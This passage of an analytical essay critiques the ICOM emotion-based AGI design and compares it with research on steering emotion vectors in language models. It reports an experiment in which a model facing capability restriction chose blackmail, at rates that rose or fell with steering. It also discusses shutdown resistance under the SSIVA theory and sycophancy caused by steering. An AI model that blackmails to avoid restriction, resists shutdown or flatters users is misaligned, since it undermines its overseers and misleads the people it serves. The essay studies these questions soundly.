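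But his objection is about who did the work in this particular system, so even someone who rejects human exceptionalism and fully expects machines to match people could make it. Kelley's team never hid the mediators, and a combination of people and software can be valuable in itself. The problem arises only when someone uses the combination's performance as evidence for ICOM.

Uplift's pace also gave people plenty of time to contribute. It ran fewer than 1,000 cycles in two and a half years, or about one a day if the count covers the whole project, and Atreides says the team designed it to run in slow motion. The policy report is the best available answer to Holloway, since the team says it took no part in the research. A better answer would have compared Uplift's work on a series of tasks with its mediators, without them, and with them but with its emotional values scrambled. The last condition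 would have tested ICOM's central idea, which none of the published experiments did.

### Outside attention and the long rebuild

ICOM has attracted little attention from other AI researchers. The most substantial outside notice is an entry in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which identified 72 active projects for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The entry lists AGI Laboratory and its mASI project but doesn't mention ICOM by name.

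The entry describes a small private company in the United States that doesn't publish its code, has humanitarian and transhumanist goals, and is active on safety. The safety rating is based on the company's own ethics page. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list for projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, so inclusion on the main list suggests they saw more evidence of actual work. However, they relied on public information and did not try to assess how much progress each project had made. The entry confirms that the project existed and published papers, but not that the system worked.

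After Uplift ended, AGI Laboratory began to rebuild the system under the name Norn. The new version, the eighth generation of ICOM, is supposed to run in real time and use more computing power as needed. Atreides says in the podcast that the team took many engineering shortcuts in the old system, which let it start its research years earlier but which it now has to fix. The team took a list of about 20 requirements to the leading graph database companies, which all said they couldn't or wouldn't meet them. The team then filed a patent on its own approach, and has to build the infrastructure itself.

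Money seems to be a large part of the delay. AGI Laboratory wrote of moving into a "Series A (Final)" funding round, but BounceWatch's *Norn.ai*, a company profile stored in June 2025, lists the company at the pre-seed stage, normally the earliest. The profile lists six employees and says that commercial deployment will follow funding. It also says that the seventh generation "set virtually every milestone in the field" between 2019 and 2022. That claim seems exaggerated, because in those years DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction and OpenAI released GPT-3.

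In the podcast, Atreides still describes the eighth generation as a work in progress. It seems not to have been publicly released or tested by December 2026, almost five years after Uplift shut down.

Atreides plans to test the system by having security experts try to break into it. He likes this approach because it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded, but very hard to prove that a system understands anything. He says nobody breached Uplift in two and a half years, although only a few people tried. Attacks by outsiders would be an improvement on the earlier experiments, in which the team mostly judged its own work. But they would test the system's security, and a system can be very secure without having anything like human motivation.

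## Would emotional motivation make an AGI safer or easier to steer?

Waser and Kelley set out the safety case for ICOM in one of their 2016 papers, *Implementing a Seed Safe/Moral Motivational System with the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM)*. They wanted a machine that behaves well because it has something like a conscience, which is different from a machine that follows orders. Their argument goes roughly like this:

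1. An AI that derives all its behavior from one top-level goal has a single point of failure.
2. People restrain themselves mainly because of moral emotions such as guilt and shame, and much less because of reasoning.
3. We know more about how humanlike minds behave, and how they go wrong, than about purely "rational" ones.
4. ICOM reproduces the part of the human mind that does the restraining.
5. ICOM is therefore a safer route to AGI than a hierarchy of goals.

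### A conscience instead of a top-level goal

Waser and Kelley take their definition of morality from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines it by its function, "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". A programmer can aim for this without first settling what is right. However, Haidt has said that the definition describes moral systems and can't serve on its own as a standard for judging them. For example, a village can suppress selfishness and cooperate well while persecuting a minority.

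They reject Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which make a robot a servant. It must not harm humans, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and may protect itself only when neither duty forbids it. Waser thinks morality should not distinguish between minds that run on neurons and minds that run on something else, so a machine with a self would be a party to the cooperation.

They also criticize Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a machine whose goals all derive from benevolence towards humans. Waser objects that this works only if the top goal never contradicts itself and nobody can replace it by accident or on purpose. Even then, he considers a world that depends on one such system too dangerous because it lacks diversity.

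The worry about a single point of failure is reasonable, but having more emotions helps only if they fail independently. If eight separate safeguards each missed half of all bad actions at random, only about one bad action in 256 would get past them all. But none of ICOM's eight values has a veto, and the same core combines them all, so enough joy can outweigh any amount of fear below the ceiling. A mistake in the core's rules would also affect every emotion at once, so ICOM seems to move the single point of failure from the goal to the rule that weighs the emotions.

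### How well moral emotions restrain people

Waser argues for moral emotions by pointing out that most people keep their appetites within legal limits, even when nobody is likely to catch them. He thinks this restraint comes largely from guilt and shame, which are effective because people can't edit them. He contrasts this with Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that wrote its own rules and scored them by usefulness. One rule quickly rose almost to the maximum score of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it, and Waser wants moral emotions to have similar protection.

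But emotions also lead people to treat each other badly. Anger motivates revenge, and disgust has often helped people treat outsiders as less than human. Even sympathy can make people unfair. In a 1995 experiment, Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

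People also restrain themselves in a world where nobody is much stronger than everybody else combined. Waser once argued that any intelligence with enough foresight would cooperate, since selfishness works only until others band together to punish it. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 that a sufficiently powerful AI needn't fear such punishment. Waser answers that groups of diverse minds eventually do better than a single huge one, though he concedes that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He therefore adds an unbreakable emotional rule that no self will want to be without peer. That would be a good rule, but it isn't a copy of human nature, since plenty of people have wanted to be without peer.

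The claim that we understand humanlike minds better is somewhat persuasive, since psychologists know far more about jealousy than about what an arbitrary optimizer would do. But that knowledge applies to ICOM only to the extent that ICOM resembles a human mind. Waser himself warns that assuming similarity may make us overlook dangers that people are protected against, such as the ability to rewrite oneself completely.

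### Steering by upbringing

A designer steers ICOM mainly through biasing, the choice of its starting values, needs and early experience. Kelley and Twyman describe layers of biasing, from what they call a "forced western emotional model" up to an ethical theory. The system's needs are tied to emotions, so a shortage might cause fear and meeting the need might bring joy. Its built-in liking for patterns encourages it to learn. Kelley expects its dislike of paradox to grow into guilt about lying, because a lie conflicts with what the system knows. The system should also feel horror when a human dies.

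The step from paradox to guilt is doubtful. A system that dislikes contradictions can avoid one by telling the truth, but it can also come to believe its own lie. People seem to do this. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was fun. The students who got $1, and so had little excuse for lying, later rated the task as more enjoyable than the others did. Replications of such studies have had mixed results, but Waser also accepts the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that humans evolved to deceive themselves so they could get away with cheating. A truly humanlike ICOM might therefore tell others falsehoods that it had come to believe.

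The same problem affects any system that chooses whatever feels better, because feeling better is an objective the system can game. Protecting the emotional code, as Lenat protected part of Eurisko, stops the system from editing its guilt but not from controlling what it thinks about. ICOM feels horror at a death only when the idea of that death reaches the core, so it can reduce the horror either by preventing deaths or by not finding out about them.

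The ethical theory at the top is the Sapient and Sentient Intelligence Value Argument (SSIVA), Kelley's view that all minds above a certain threshold, human or not, have equal moral value. Potential intelligence also counts, so babies are presumably included. SSIVA is meant to stop a highly intelligent machine from concluding that its intelligence makes it matter more. But if equal values add up and the machine can copy itself, a thousand copies would matter more than a hundred people. To avoid this, Kelley would need another rule about how to treat copies or how to add up value.

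It is also unclear how eight emotions could represent a principle like this one. New items take their values from related ones, so a stranger who looks like someone the system dislikes starts at a disadvantage, although SSIVA gives both people equal value. Plutchik describes guilt as a combination of joy and fear, but riding a roller coaster can also combine them, so those two values alone would not identify guilt. Kelley could fairly reply that the context tree contains the details and the numbers only evaluate them, but something must then recognize from the details that this is a lie or that this being is above the threshold. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies to AI ethics the cybernetics theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and eight numbers are hardly a model of a moral situation.

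If SSIVA instead overrides the emotions whenever the two conflict, ICOM has a top-level principle, and Waser and Kelley's objections to Friendly AI would apply to it too.

### Predictable, trainable or obedient?

"Steerable" can mean predictable, trainable or obedient. ICOM's designers don't promise obedience. A moral agent is supposed to refuse a bad order, but it will also refuse a good one if its conscience is mistaken. An order to shut down is an especially hard case, because under SSIVA permanently deleting a machine above the threshold would be comparable to killing a person.

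ICOM seems trainable in principle, since it comes to favor actions that brought it pleasure. Prediction is the weakest of the three. Kelley's papers report that small changes in the order of input can produce large differences in the system's later state. This is somewhat surprising, because simple averaging would make such differences fade. If two copies of a system differ by 2 points of fear, and each moves halfway towards every new input, they will differ by only about 0.002 after receiving the same ten inputs.

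A difference between two copies of the system can last if it affects what they do. Suppose a copy runs away whenever its fear is above 3, and on meeting a dog one copy has a fear of 4 and the other a fear of 2. The first leaves and remembers a frightening dog, while the second stays to play and remembers a friendly one. From then on they seek out different experiences. People are like this too, so it makes ICOM more humanlike, but it also makes it harder to test. Ten inputs can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, more than the number of cycles in all 40 of the Series 4 experiments.

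Kelley and his colleagues have several safeguards against "computer mental illness", his term for the instability that extreme emotional values can cause, but each safeguard has a drawback.

One safeguard is a limit on each emotional value. If the limit is 10 and one human death causes a horror of 10, a thousand deaths can't cause more horror than one. On a scale that flattens gradually, a thousand deaths would cause slightly more horror, but the difference might be too small to outweigh anything else.

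The subconscious state protects the system from a single bad experience, but not from a long series of them. At the rate in the dog example, 69 similar inputs would move the subconscious state halfway to the inputs' emotional values.

The team can also tune a system by comparing it with a baseline copy. This should reveal drift, but a system that learns is supposed to differ from its baseline. Two copies that work properly may also differ because they received inputs in a different order, so someone still has to decide which differences indicate a problem.

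The human mediators are probably the best safeguard. Kelley compares them to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. An mASI can't get far ahead of its mediators, and Uplift was slow enough for its team to notice trouble. However, this safety comes from slowness and human involvement, which would help with almost any AI, emotional or not. The planned real-time version would lose much of this safety. Uplift's conclusions also held when Atreides tampered with its emotional input. That is reassuring if an attacker is tampering, but less so if a mediator is trying to correct a mistake.

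### Better-developed cases for humanlike motives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked out a similar idea in much more detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his account, in which the brain has a learning subsystem that can learn almost anything and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the goals and rewards. This is fairly close to ICOM's division between understanding and value. Byrnes sees two broad paths to safety. One is to build an AGI with humanlike social instincts, and the other is to decide what motives an AGI should have and control them directly.

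In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving human family would not be enough. A crocodile raised in the same family would not turn out like the children, because it lacks the instincts that make children care what their parents think. Early experience, which is a large part of biasing, can therefore work only if the AGI has the right instincts.

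Byrnes has spent years studying what the innate part might be in people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes a hypothetical "compassion / spite circuit" centered on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. One of its effects is what he calls Approval Reward, roughly the pleasure of having others think well of us. Approval Reward can lead to very different values. His example in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is a child who takes pride in an encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses, perhaps because the cool older kids do or because the child loves the films.

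He also argues, in *Reward Function Design*, that human social drives respond to what happens inside the brain as well as to outward behavior. This matters because a machine punished only for visible lies may learn to lie better. ICOM has an advantage here, since its core evaluates thoughts and could in principle attach guilt to a plan before the system acts on it. But the core would have to recognize the plan as a lie, which again raises the problem of how much eight numbers can represent.

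Byrnes claims much less for his approach than Waser and Kelley do for theirs. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that designing AI rewards has "no good solution" yet, and that his account of human social instincts needs far more experimental data. If these instincts are still so poorly understood, it is hard to see how ICOM could already reproduce them.

Even the right motives might not last. A project by Herd and Jilk, described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research*, looks at the risks of combining mammal-like motivation with powerful learning. A system's motives and concepts can both drift as it learns. If ICOM's idea of a human changed, its horror at human deaths could remain just as strong but apply to the wrong things.

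In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that are made of soft, vulnerable materials and must keep their own condition within safe bounds, as living things do. Such a robot would feel how well it was doing, which would give it a reason to care about what it does. They also suggest giving it empathy by linking its feelings to those of others, so that it would behave well towards them.

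Man and Damasio's proposal explains fear better than ICOM does. According to *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, the brain's core task is to anticipate the body's needs, and it did not evolve to experience emotions. ICOM's needs rules cover a little of this, but it mostly has emotions without the bodily needs they would track. As a safety proposal, though, Man and Damasio's has a drawback. A robot that cares about its own survival has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off, and its empathy would have to be strong enough to overcome that.

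### Emotions inside language models

The best evidence that emotion-like states can control an AI's behavior comes from language models, which weren't designed around emotions. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and recorded the pattern of activity inside the model that went with each one. They could then strengthen or weaken these patterns, or "emotion vectors", while the model was running and see what changed.

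In one test, an early version of the model worked as an assistant in a simulated company that was about to restrict the model's capabilities, and it could blackmail someone over an affair. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that it normally chose blackmail 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the rate rose to 72%, and when they steered the other way, it fell to 0%. This is a much better experiment than any on ICOM, because the researchers changed the emotional values directly and counted how often the system chose blackmail.

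The results partly support Waser and Kelley's idea of steering through emotion, but they also show why it is difficult. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?*, strengthening "happy", "loving" and "calm" made Claude sycophantic, agreeing with people when it shouldn't have. Biasing ICOM towards joy and trust might have the same effect.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller models with public weights. In both, the main dimension along which the emotion vectors differed correlated with pleasantness, at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used 211,000 texts labeled by emotion to find directions for pleasantness and arousal. The emotions formed a circle when plotted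 along these two directions. These results look more like the two basic dimensions in Barrett's theory than Plutchik's eight separate emotions, although Plutchik also arranged his in a circle.

The effects on behavior have been less consistent. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, used a similar blackmail scenario with 100 trials per condition:

| Condition | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
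| No steering | 86% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| Calm removed | 91% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are small. With this many trials, even the gap between 82% and 91% could fairly easily be chance. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* used Llama 3.1 8B and found that steering had a strong effect in the wrong direction. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* tested a smaller Gemma model and had more success. The signal that seemed to represent the decision to blackmail was of little use for controlling it, but adjusting a nearby signal for desperation versus calm could make blackmail more or less frequent. Emotional steering evidently works in some models, but engineers would have to check each one.

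The vectors also may not represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the kind of situation that usually causes it. The "desperate" vector might represent something like "no good options left". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that banning the emotion word from the stories doesn't solve this, because a story about a desperate man still contains words such as "arrest". Directions built only from how words occur together in text picked the right emotion out of twelve about 30% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. However, word statistics can't explain the blackmail results, because those came from changing the model's own activity. For safety, it may not matter much whether engineers call the vector an emotion or a situation, as long as turning it down reliably prevents blackmail.

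The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude represents emotional concepts but deny that it has functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross find nothing like this in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the next word much as any other information would. As described, ICOM comes closer to their standard, because its emotional states persist from one thought to the next and help determine which thoughts it returns to. That may make it a better model of emotion, but it doesn't clearly make it safer. Narrowed attention helps a person escape from a dog, but an AGI that feels threatened should probably consider more options than usual.
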